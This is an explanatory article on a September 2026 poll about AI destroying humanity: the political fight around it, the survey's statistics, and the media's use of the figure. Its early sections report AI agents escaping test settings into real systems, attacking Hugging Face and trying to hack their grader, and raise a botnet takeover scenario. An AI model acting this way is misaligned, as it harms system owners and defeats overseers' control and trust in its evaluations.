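# How Washington used Politico's September 2026 poll on AI destroying humanity

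## What was Washington arguing about when the poll came out?

On Wednesday 16 September 2026, Politico published a poll on whether Americans think advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Public First, a London research firm, had surveyed US adults, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The poll came out eight days into a political fight. A researcher had quit a leading AI company with a warning of human extinction, and the company's chief executive had then asked the whole industry to slow down. President Donald Trump had called the danger a hoax.

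Washington was arguing about frontier AI, the most capable AI models at any given time. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Their models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step, and in the summer of 2026 some of these agents did things nobody had asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed, within about a week of one another, that some of their models had escaped from a test setting and entered real computer systems without permission, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter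 asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

### The resignation of 8 September

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and explained why on the social platform X. He alleged that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, and a self-improving system helps build its own, better successors. Coxon also said that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," and that executives who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private.

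Only colleagues could check a claim about what they say in private, and two of them answered the same night under their own names, in posts that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

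The 10% was Hubinger's personal estimate of the probability of extinction, and Axios said such warnings "are impossible to validate or appraise." Politico's 63% is the share of people who hold a particular opinion about that risk. Both figures circulated in the same month, so a careless reader could easily mistake the 63% for the probability of extinction.

Huamani said Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That is probably too high, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported over 115 million *views* of the resignation post, and one person can account for several views. Still, the episode was far bigger than its predecessors. Fortune counted it as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier developers since 2023, and cited Hubinger's public support as one difference this time.

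Critics said Anthropic and OpenAI were hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them as the dominant firms. Coxon replied that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That rules out a financial motive for him, but not for Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic. Still, a company trying to impress investors would hardly want its alignment lead to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future products.

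By Friday 11 September the alarm had reached the House of Representatives. Solender (2026) obtained a letter, reported in *Scoop*, in which Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, urged Speaker Mike Johnson to bring the House back "immediately" and keep it in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards. The House was scheduled to work one more week and then break until 9 November, after the midterm elections of 3 November. Bipartisan bills already existed. The AI Kill Switch Act would require every AI system to keep some way for humans to slow it or shut it down, and the FRONTIER Act would set national rules for developing and deploying new models. Johnson had given no sign that the House would vote on either before the election.

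### Amodei asks for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which said that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI. The second was an incident at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that an equally badly behaved but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe, and that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He presented this as a worry, and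 it extrapolates from one serious incident and several milder ones.

Amodei wanted a slowdown, which means deliberately developing more capable AI at a reduced pace, rather than a pause, which means stopping that development for a time. He wrote in the essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He thought the calls for a pause or slowdown in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought current models could teach them a great deal, and that even an extra year or two of study might greatly reduce the risk. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was pushing for a pause and for a ban on the most advanced AI. In the weeks that followed, politicians and reporters often treated a slowdown and a pause as the same thing, and a person who fears AI may want either of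 them, or neither.

The first step of Amodei's plan, which Anthropic could take alone, was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where laws made this difficult. The last and hardest step was coordination with authoritarian states.

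Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, and three of his competitors expressed agreement the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details still needed work.

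The four companies had agreed on a direction, but they differed on the details and had agreed on little that a legislator could have turned into a bill. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China, and for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Altman stressed government help with international coordination. Musk's endorsement was three words long, and Anthropic was a major customer for his data centers.

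### Johnson and Trump respond

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, answered late Saturday night. He wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to slow down, they should do it without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, people would know that the appeal was either a bid for "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, or "an election-season psyop."

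Johnson took a similar position on television on Sunday 13 September. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him telling CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier" to know the technology's ins and outs. He also told NBC that "some guardrails" were necessary and that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution." He opposed an "emergency moratorium," however, and pointed out that the AI companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be. He proposed a meeting of Trump, members of Congress and the heads of the companies. Trump and Johnson appeared with technology executives at the White House on 29 September, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported.

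Trump was blunter, posting on Monday 14 September that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX," and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026), he also wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that "the only one that is happy about it is China." He argued that any constraint on American companies would let China overtake them. The same day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview in Los Angeles and assured the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over." Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

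The China argument divided the camps less than it seemed to. Amodei had accepted a version of it. He said democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed, and that beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. Johnson also wanted guardrails that let the country keep its edge. It was still unsettled how large the American lead was and whether the country could safely give up any of it, though Trump's position was that it could not.

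Trump and Sacks also disagreed about why the companies' calls for regulation were suspicious, though neither seemed to notice. Sacks suspected that regulation would enrich the companies, while Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy."

On Tuesday 15 September Johnson turned down the requests to keep the House in town. According to Shutt (2026), in *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability*, he first cited a 273-page report from a bipartisan task force, published in December 2024, as proof that Congress was "right there where we need to be." Moments later he said that nobody yet knew what legislation should look like, because the frontier developers had moved many steps beyond the report. He said the companies should "self-police." The House left for a seven-week campaign break the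 next day, when Politico published the poll. Leaders sent members home a day early, before a Kentucky Republican could force a vote on impeaching the defense secretary.

### Sanders, Bannon and the party line

So far, the argument looks like one between Republicans and Democrats. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted "decisive action now" to slow development, and House Democrats met privately on the Tuesday to discuss AI. Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, had arranged for experts to brief fellow senators the next day.

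Not everyone followed the party line. On Tuesday 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and still an ally, both spoke at an AI conference in Washington. Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, reported for Scripps News that they agreed that AI is dangerous if left unchecked and that Washington was moving too slowly to rein it in. Agreeing on the problem is easier than agreeing on a law, but Bannon, one of Trump's best-known supporters, was openly disagreeing with him one day after the "hoax" posts.

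Bannon was not alone on the right. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press overview published by ABC News. Republicans also co-sponsored both the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills. Other senators doubted Congress's ability to act more than they doubted the danger. Senator Rick Scott of Florida listed work Congress had failed to finish, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment."

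### What a number could do

Nearly all the evidence in this argument came from people with a stake in it. The warnings came from researchers and executives at companies that stood to gain or lose from regulation. The reassurance came from a president who had tied himself to the AI boom and a man who sells the chips. By contrast, most respondents to a national poll would own no shares in Anthropic and would not be up for re-election in November.

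The poll was close to ideal for those who wanted Congress to act. Trump and Sacks had described the alarm as the work of Democrats and self-interested companies, but a majority of the public is hard to dismiss as either. The poll also came at a good time, 48 days before the midterms. Berkowitz had already observed that legislators were realizing "there are points to be won by cracking down." A Republican uneasy about the White House's position could cite voters' fear without endorsing Amodei or Sanders.

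Opponents of regulation could use the same number, because a hoax can also cause widespread fear. Anyone who thought that the companies and the press had manufactured the panic could take 63% as a measure of their success, and as a reason for leaders to calm the public rather than legislate. Johnson had already told Americans not to panic, and his members were now going home, where they would face seven weeks of questions from the public.

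## What did the poll ask, and where does 63% come from?

Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online from Sunday 13 to Tuesday 15 September 2026, and Politico published the results the next day. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups, according to a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu in The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Public First lists media organizations, charities and companies such as Uber Eats among its clients. It had polled Americans for Politico before, on tariffs and on a trade deal with Britain.

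Amodei published his call for a slowdown on the Saturday, before the survey began, so everyone in the sample answered after it. Trump posted that the danger was a hoax on the Monday, after the survey had started, so some of his voters answered before they could have known his view. The poll recorded what Americans thought during a week of exceptionally alarming news about AI, and some of them may have felt differently a month earlier or later.

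### Adding up the answers

The main question was how great a risk there is that advanced AI will destroy humanity. The 63% figure combines the 17% of respondents who said "almost certain," the 20% who said "significant" and the 26% who said "moderate." The Express Tribune rounded the total to "about two-thirds," while Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported 63%.

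At the other end of the scale, 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), published by the technology site Futurism. Neither outlet accounted for the remaining 15% of the sample, most of whom probably did not know.

"Moderate" was the most popular of the three answers that make up the 63%. Counting only "significant" and "almost certain" gives 37%, still well above the 22% who saw little or no risk. (By coincidence, 37% is also the share of respondents who chose none of the three answers.) If the undecided are counted as the least worried, the median respondent answered "moderate." So it is accurate to say that most Americans saw at least a moderate risk, but not that most called it significant.

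It is hard to know what people meant by these words. One person might call a 1 in 1,000 chance of AI destroying humanity "moderate" because the outcome is so terrible, and another might use the word for a 1 in 3 chance. Hubinger, who estimates the chance at more than 10%, could reasonably have chosen either "moderate" or "significant."

Respondents could have taken an "almost certain" risk to mean either that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or that it almost certainly *could*, which is a much weaker claim. Landymore took it in the weaker sense. Neither outlet mentioned a deadline, and The Express Tribune wrote of AI "eventually" destroying humanity, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2028 and someone who expected one in 2200 could have given the same answer. Both outlets paraphrased the question, and the full wording might clear up some of this ambiguity.

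### Pausing AI, and whether its leaders are sincere

Public First also asked whether AI development should pause or continue. Forty-eight percent of respondents agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The remaining 21% chose neither.

| | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
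|---|---|---|---|
| Saw at least a moderate risk | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Wanted a pause | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Wanted development to continue | 31% | 28% | 40% |

Each of these two answers combines an opinion with a reason for it. Someone who wanted a pause but thought AI was nowhere near good enough, or who wanted development to continue mainly because of China, would have had to pick the closest fit. Neither answer described the slowdown that Amodei had asked for. The Express Tribune nonetheless introduced the result as support for "slowing AI development," so some coverage of the poll already confused a pause with a slowdown.

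At least 15% of adults saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause, since 63% saw such a risk and only 48% chose a pause. The true share is probably higher, because some people who chose a pause may have had other worries, or may have seen only a small risk that they thought was not worth taking.

About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the companies' products look more powerful or important. Critics had made the same accusation after Coxon's resignation. Respondents who thought the leaders were sincere did not necessarily share their fears.

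### Working out the margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample of 2,064 people will usually miss the true figure slightly, because a different 2,064 people would have given slightly different answers. The margin of error measures how far off chance alone is likely to put the result. To calculate it, take the share of people who gave an answer (*p*) and the number of people in the sample (*n*), and find the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error:

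standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For the 63% figure, *p* is 0.63 and *n* is 2,064, so the standard error is the square root of (0.63 × 0.37) / 2,064, or about 1.06 percentage points. In about 95 of every 100 random samples, the result is within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Here that is about 2.1 points, which gives a range of about 61% to 65%.

The published margin of 2.2 points comes from the same formula with *p* set to 0.5, the value at which chance errors are largest. Pollsters like to publish this single margin because it is wide enough for every answer in the survey.

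On this calculation, chance could not plausibly have produced 63% if the true figure were below half. "Two-thirds" slightly overstates the result, since 66.7% lies just above the range. The range for the 48% who wanted a pause is about 46% to 50%, so the poll gives no good reason to say that a majority wanted one. But a pause was clearly more popular than continued development, because its 17-point lead has a margin of error of only about 4 points.

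The formula assumes that every respondent counts equally, which is rarely true. A sample nearly always contains too many people of some kinds and too few of others, so pollsters weight it by counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one. This brings the sample closer to the country as a whole, but it also increases random error because the result depends more on the people with large weights.

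Some pollsters widen their margins to allow for this. *National Survey of American Adults* (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2026) has a margin of 4.05 points for 1,000 people, where the simple formula gives 3.1. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of 1,320 adults, has a margin of 3.48 points instead of 2.7. Both margins are about 30% wider than the formula gives. Public First's 2.2 points match the simple formula, so the firm apparently made no such allowance. Widening its margin by 30% puts the 63% figure between about 60% and 66%.

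### Did Harris and Trump voters really differ?

Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Results for such subgroups are less precise because they contain fewer people. In a November survey of 1,705 adults, for example, Ipsos (2026) gave a margin of error of 2.4 points for the whole sample, but 4.3 for the 538 Democrats and 4.6 for the 477 Republicans.

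Neither The Express Tribune nor Landymore reported how many Harris and Trump voters took part, so the calculation here assumes 700 of each, with each group making up about a third of the sample. That is plausible. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), an advocacy group's online poll of 1,007 likely voters, included 394 Harris voters and 368 Trump voters. The same proportions in a sample of 2,064 would give roughly 810 and 750, but Public First's groups were probably smaller because it surveyed all adults, including many who do not vote.

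With 700 people in each group, the standard error is 1.73 points for the Harris voters and 1.85 for the Trump voters. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5 points, so the true gap probably lies between 5 and 15 points. If the two groups held the same view, a gap of ten points or more would appear in fewer than 1 in 10,000 polls.

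This result does not depend much on the assumption of 700. Even with margins of error 30% wider to allow for weighting, chance would be a reasonable explanation only if each group had fewer than about 300 people. Harris voters almost certainly worried more. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* also found a political gap, with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned.

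Still, the range for Trump voters is about 56% to 64%, so most of them saw at least a moderate risk of something Trump called a hoax. Landymore also reported that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to choose "almost certain." The ten-point gap must therefore come entirely from people who answered "significant" or "moderate." The Express Tribune noted concern among both men and women and across age groups.

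Harris and Trump voters disagreed more about what to do. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 30 points, and Trump voters preferred it by only 4. The lead among the 700 Trump voters has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, so it is unclear which option they favored. A politician could accurately cite the poll to say that most Trump voters saw a risk, but not that they preferred a pause.

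The totals also give a rough idea of what everyone else thought. If Harris voters and Trump voters each made up a third of the sample, about 59% of the remaining third, mostly people who did not vote in 2024, must have seen at least a moderate risk for the average to come to 63%. By the same arithmetic, about 42% of them wanted a pause and 25% wanted development to continue, which leaves a third who chose neither. This group was about as worried as the Trump voters but far less likely to choose either option. These estimates shift by a point or two if the Harris and Trump groups were somewhat smaller.

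### What the margin of error leaves out

All of these calculations treat the respondents as a random sample of American adults, in which every adult had a known chance of being included. Online polls can meet that standard, as did the Annenberg survey, which used an online panel recruited at random. But many quick online polls rely on people who have signed up to take surveys, and this one, which reached 2,064 adults in three days, probably did too. Neither outlet reported how Public First found its respondents.

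In the notes to a survey of teenagers, NORC (2025), a research organization at the University of Chicago, described a volunteer panel that recruits through emails, phone alerts and banners. Nobody therefore knows each person's chance of taking part, and nobody can calculate a response rate. Narrative Strategies, a consultancy, recruited voters for one of its polls through an online marketplace for survey respondents. It set quotas for age, race, education and other traits, and screened out duplicate and inattentive respondents. Quotas and screening help, but they do not make the sample random. A pollster can still apply the margin-of-error formula to such a sample, and the result will look as precise as one from a random sample.

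For a similar British poll in August, Public First surveyed 2,007 UK adults online and anonymously, then weighted the results by "interlocking age and gender, region and social grade" (Walkden, 2026, *New Polling for POLITICO*). Interlocking means that the firm matched combinations of age and gender, such as young women, to their share of the population, rather than matching age and gender separately. Social grade is a British way of classifying people by occupation, so the firm presumably used something else in the United States, such as education or income. Public First published full tables for an earlier American poll (Walkden, 2025, *New Polling for Politico on Tariffs*). Similar tables for the September poll would replace the assumed 700 voters with real numbers.

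The British list does not include how people voted, but Cluverius and Castro Cornejo weighted their American sample by 2024 vote. If Public First did not weight by vote, its sample might have had too many Harris voters, but that would hardly have changed the total. If the share of Harris voters was five percentage points too high and the share of Trump voters five points too low, the 63% figure would be off by just half a point, because the two groups' answers were only ten points apart.

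A bigger worry is that people who join online panels may think about AI differently from people of the same age, sex and region who do not. They are presumably comfortable with computers, which might make them less afraid of AI. They may also spend more time online, where Coxon's warning had spread widely, which might make them more afraid. Weighting by age or region would not fix either problem. Caughey et al. (2020) explain in *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias* that weights can reduce bias but rely on assumptions about who takes part and why. The margin of error also leaves out the effects of question wording and order, as Fox News (2026) warns in the notes to its July poll.

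Nobody can calculate the size of these errors from the published results, but an error of several points would not be surprising, so the range of 61% to 65% is too narrow as a guide to what all Americans think. Only a much larger error would overturn the majority. Suppose half of American adults would never join an online panel, and the poll was exactly right about the other half. For the true total to be 50%, the share who see at least a moderate risk would have to be 37% among those who would never join, compared with 63% among those who would. That 26-point difference would be more than twice the gap between Harris voters and Trump voters.

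## Who took up the figure in the first days, and for what?

Josh Marshall, the founder and editor-in-chief of the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, wrote about the poll on the afternoon of 16 September. The link in his post has a tag from Playbook, Politico's daily newsletter, so he probably found the poll there. Playbook has many readers in Congress and the White House, and some of them likely saw the figure the same day.

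Marshall reported the percentages correctly but slightly overstated the question. He said it was about "the extinction of humanity," although someone could expect AI to destroy civilization but leave survivors. He also took "almost certain" in its stronger sense, to mean that AI will destroy humanity rather than that it could.

### Danger or dislike?

Marshall warned that on this issue nobody should assume majority opinion is "a good proxy for reality," and he did not cite the poll to show that AI is dangerous. His caution is justified, because few people can judge for themselves whether an AI system could escape human control, so they rely on those who seem to know. About half of the respondents thought that the AI leaders who warn of extinction were sincere, and the survey began the day after Amodei's essay. If people got their opinion from Coxon and Amodei, the 63% figure reflects those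 warnings and does not confirm them. Someone who cites the researchers and the poll as separate reasons to expect a catastrophe is partly counting the same evidence twice.

This objection does not apply to a politician who cites a poll to show what voters want the government to do, since voters are the authority on that.

Marshall instead took the figure as a sign of how much Americans hate and fear AI, and called the depth of that feeling "almost unfathomable." Negative opinion was widespread. In a survey in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive one. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cited YouGov polling in which negative views of AI had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years.

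But the Politico poll asked how large a risk is, and a person can see a large risk in something without hating it. Hubinger works at a company that builds AI and puts the chance of extinction above 10%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) separates worry from anger. Half of Americans were worried about AI, and so were 48% of those who used it every day. Daily users presumably get something out of AI, so their worry is weak evidence of hostility. Anger is closer to what Marshall described. The share of Americans who were angry rose quickly, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but was still less than half of the 63% in the Politico poll.

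"Depth" is also questionable. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. The poll ended in early June, before the summer's incidents, so AI may have mattered more to voters by September.

### Do the parties hardly differ?

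Marshall wrote that there was "little difference between Republicans and Democrats" on the risk, as with data centers. The published comparison was between Harris voters and Trump voters, who don't match the two parties exactly, since many independents voted for one or the other and some members of each party did not vote. The two groups of voters differed by ten points, which is almost certainly too much to be chance.

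Ten points is small by the standards of American politics in 2026, however. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary of an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, gives some comparisons:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved of Trump's performance as president | 4% | 77% | 73 points |
| Approved of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 points |
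| Put safety before innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 points |

If about 350 respondents came from each party, the seven-point gap on safety has a margin of error of about six points, so the parties may have agreed almost completely. Axios also cited a May Economist/YouGov poll with a similar gap, in which 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast.

Marshall was broadly right about how worried the two parties were. His remark would be misleading if applied to the remedy, because Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 30 points and Trump voters by only 4. It would be even more misleading if applied to opinions of Trump, because most Republicans wanted safety first, but only 18% disapproved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure.

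The gap may also depend on who is in power. In late 2024, under a Democratic president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust AI to act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%, according to Rutgers University. Less than two years later, with Trump promoting the technology, Harris voters were the more worried group. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests neither party has a long-settled view of AI.

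### Are data centers a separate issue?

Finally, Marshall claimed that fear of extinction and the "even more overwhelming" opposition to data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, are "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing."

Opposition to data centers was not obviously more common than fear of extinction. *Public anxiety surges as AI integration outpaces trust* reported a poll in which 65% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their own neighborhoods, about the same as the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. People also tend to object more to construction near their homes than elsewhere, so opposition to data centers in general may be lower. In Marshall's defense, opposing a building is a firmer position than calling a risk "moderate." Only 37% called the risk "significant" or "almost certain," and opposition to data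 centers is clearly more common than that.

It is harder to tell whether the two opinions are separate. If both percentages hold for American adults as a whole, at least 28% of adults must hold both views, because 63% and 65% add up to 128%. At most, 63% hold both. If the opinions were unrelated, about 41% would hold both (0.63 × 0.65). A share well above that would suggest that the same people tend to object to both, perhaps because they distrust the companies. A pollster would have to ask the same people both questions to find out.

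Some politicians had already connected data centers with the fear of losing control of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a March bill, quotes a question from a 2023 open letter: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The bill's drafters offered a halt to construction partly as an answer to that fear. In early September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders and Bannon's alliance against data centers as part of the same political realignment as the argument about extinction. Voters may still keep the two issues separate, since someone can worry about an electricity bill without having an opinion on superintelligence.

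### Common Dreams, Sanders and Van Hollen

The progressive news site Common Dreams took up the figure before Marshall did. Its article, published at 7:54 a.m. Washington time, had a headline that said 63% of Americans "Fear AI Could End Humanity as Industry 'Corruption' Called Out." The two parts of the headline had little to do with each other. In the results that other outlets reported, the closest the poll came to corruption was its question about whether AI leaders believe their own warnings.

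The headline does not name the person who alleged corruption. Sen. Bernie Sanders is the most likely candidate, since Common Dreams listed him among the article's subjects and he had been making similar accusations for some time, but it could have been another critic of the industry. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, published by his office, Sanders said the industry had spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting. CBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders calls on Democratic leaders to end "corrupt system" of super PAC donations* reported that he had also asked party leaders to end a "corrupt system" of donations through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections.

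Sanders was not reacting to the poll that week. He had announced his bill on 3 September in a release from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. He held a private briefing for senators on the day Politico published the poll, but the plan for it was public by 10 September, three days before Public First began its survey. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) named the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra.

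Common Dreams also quoted Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, who said, "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place." He wanted mandatory safeguards and a "comprehensive testing regime." The quotation does not mention the poll, and he may well have spoken before he knew the result, since the article was online before 8 a.m. on the day of the poll's release. Common Dreams placed his words beside the 63% figure, but on this evidence he did not cite it himself.

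The 63% was the share of Americans who saw a risk, but a reader could easily take it as the share who agreed with Van Hollen. Only 48% chose a pause, and it is unclear whether Van Hollen was asking for one. Pumping the brakes sounds like a slowdown, but "until we have rules in place" sounds more like a pause.

Other polls would have supported Van Hollen's proposal for mandatory rules better, because their questions were much closer to it. Rutgers University found that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, compared with 25% who wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

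Van Hollen was still making the same case in November, when he was running against Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, reported that Van Hollen called for independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and for making developers liable for the risks they create. He cited recent cyber disruptions and fears of AI hacking as reasons to act quickly.

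### "Terrified" and "about two-thirds"

By Friday 18 September, Futurism had picked up the number in an article by Landymore headlined "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI." The poll does not support that headline. The 63% includes the 26% of respondents who called the risk "moderate," and a terrified person would probably choose a stronger word. Without those respondents, the share is 37%. The word "now" also implies that Americans were less afraid before, which a single survey cannot show.

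The article itself was more careful. Landymore wrote that most Americans had "some apocalyptic fears" and ended by saying that they were split on how to respond. He overstated the public's trust when he wrote that it was "buying what AI leaders are saying," since only about half of respondents thought the leaders meant it. He called the 26% who doubted the leaders' sincerity "a loud minority." They outnumbered the 22% who saw little or no risk.

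Anadolu's report in The Express Tribune was calmer, but it also contained errors. The smallest was rounding 63% up to "about two-thirds." The line under the headline said that two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk." It left out the words "at least," and so attributed to two-thirds of the sample an answer that about a quarter gave. It also described respondents as warning of a risk when they were answering a pollster's question. The report said the poll highlighted "growing public concern." Concern probably was growing, given the rise in anger that Rutgers found, but this poll could not show it.

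The same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) gave readers a very different impression of public opinion than Landymore's headline did. It presented its own poll under a headline saying that Americans wanted "to slow development but not stop it," and noted that they were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. The Politico poll could not have produced that headline because it offered respondents only a pause or continued development.

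### Trump, the companies and the sceptics

Outlets also mentioned opponents of regulation alongside the figure. The Express Tribune gave the result for Trump voters and immediately added that the president had "downplayed the fears about AI." His best-known remarks came before the poll was published, although this wording can make him seem to be dismissing it. On Sunday 13 September, the day the survey began, he accepted that AI needed some regulation but blamed the warnings about it on unnamed "negative forces," according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He called the danger a hoax the next day, two days before Politico published anything from the poll.

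The industry leaders who called for a slowdown were not responding to the poll either. The Express Tribune and Landymore both mentioned Amodei, Altman and Musk in their reports on it, but all three had made their calls before Public First began polling. Those calls may have influenced the result.

Republicans in Congress were already divided. The day before the poll, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. On the morning of the poll, Touchberry (2026) wrote in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans but that lawmakers were "all over the map" even within their own parties. Hawley had made up his mind before the 63% figure came out, though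 it might have helped him persuade a colleague.

That Saturday, Tegmark said Washington was at last taking concern about AI seriously, after the Senate briefing and the conference where Sanders and Bannon had spoken (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He wanted an "FDA for AI," a regulator modeled on the agency that approves drugs. The poll caused neither the briefing nor the conference, since the conference took place the day before the poll came out and Sanders had planned the briefing well before that.

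Sceptics on the left and the right had published their arguments before the poll came out. On 4 September, Bolt (2026) argued in *Bernie Sanders' War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign*, on the conservative site Townhall, that Sanders's bill served the industry's marketing and put American innovation at risk. On 15 September, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) raised a different objection in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect. They suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because the companies were spending investors' money so fast, and asked why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws.

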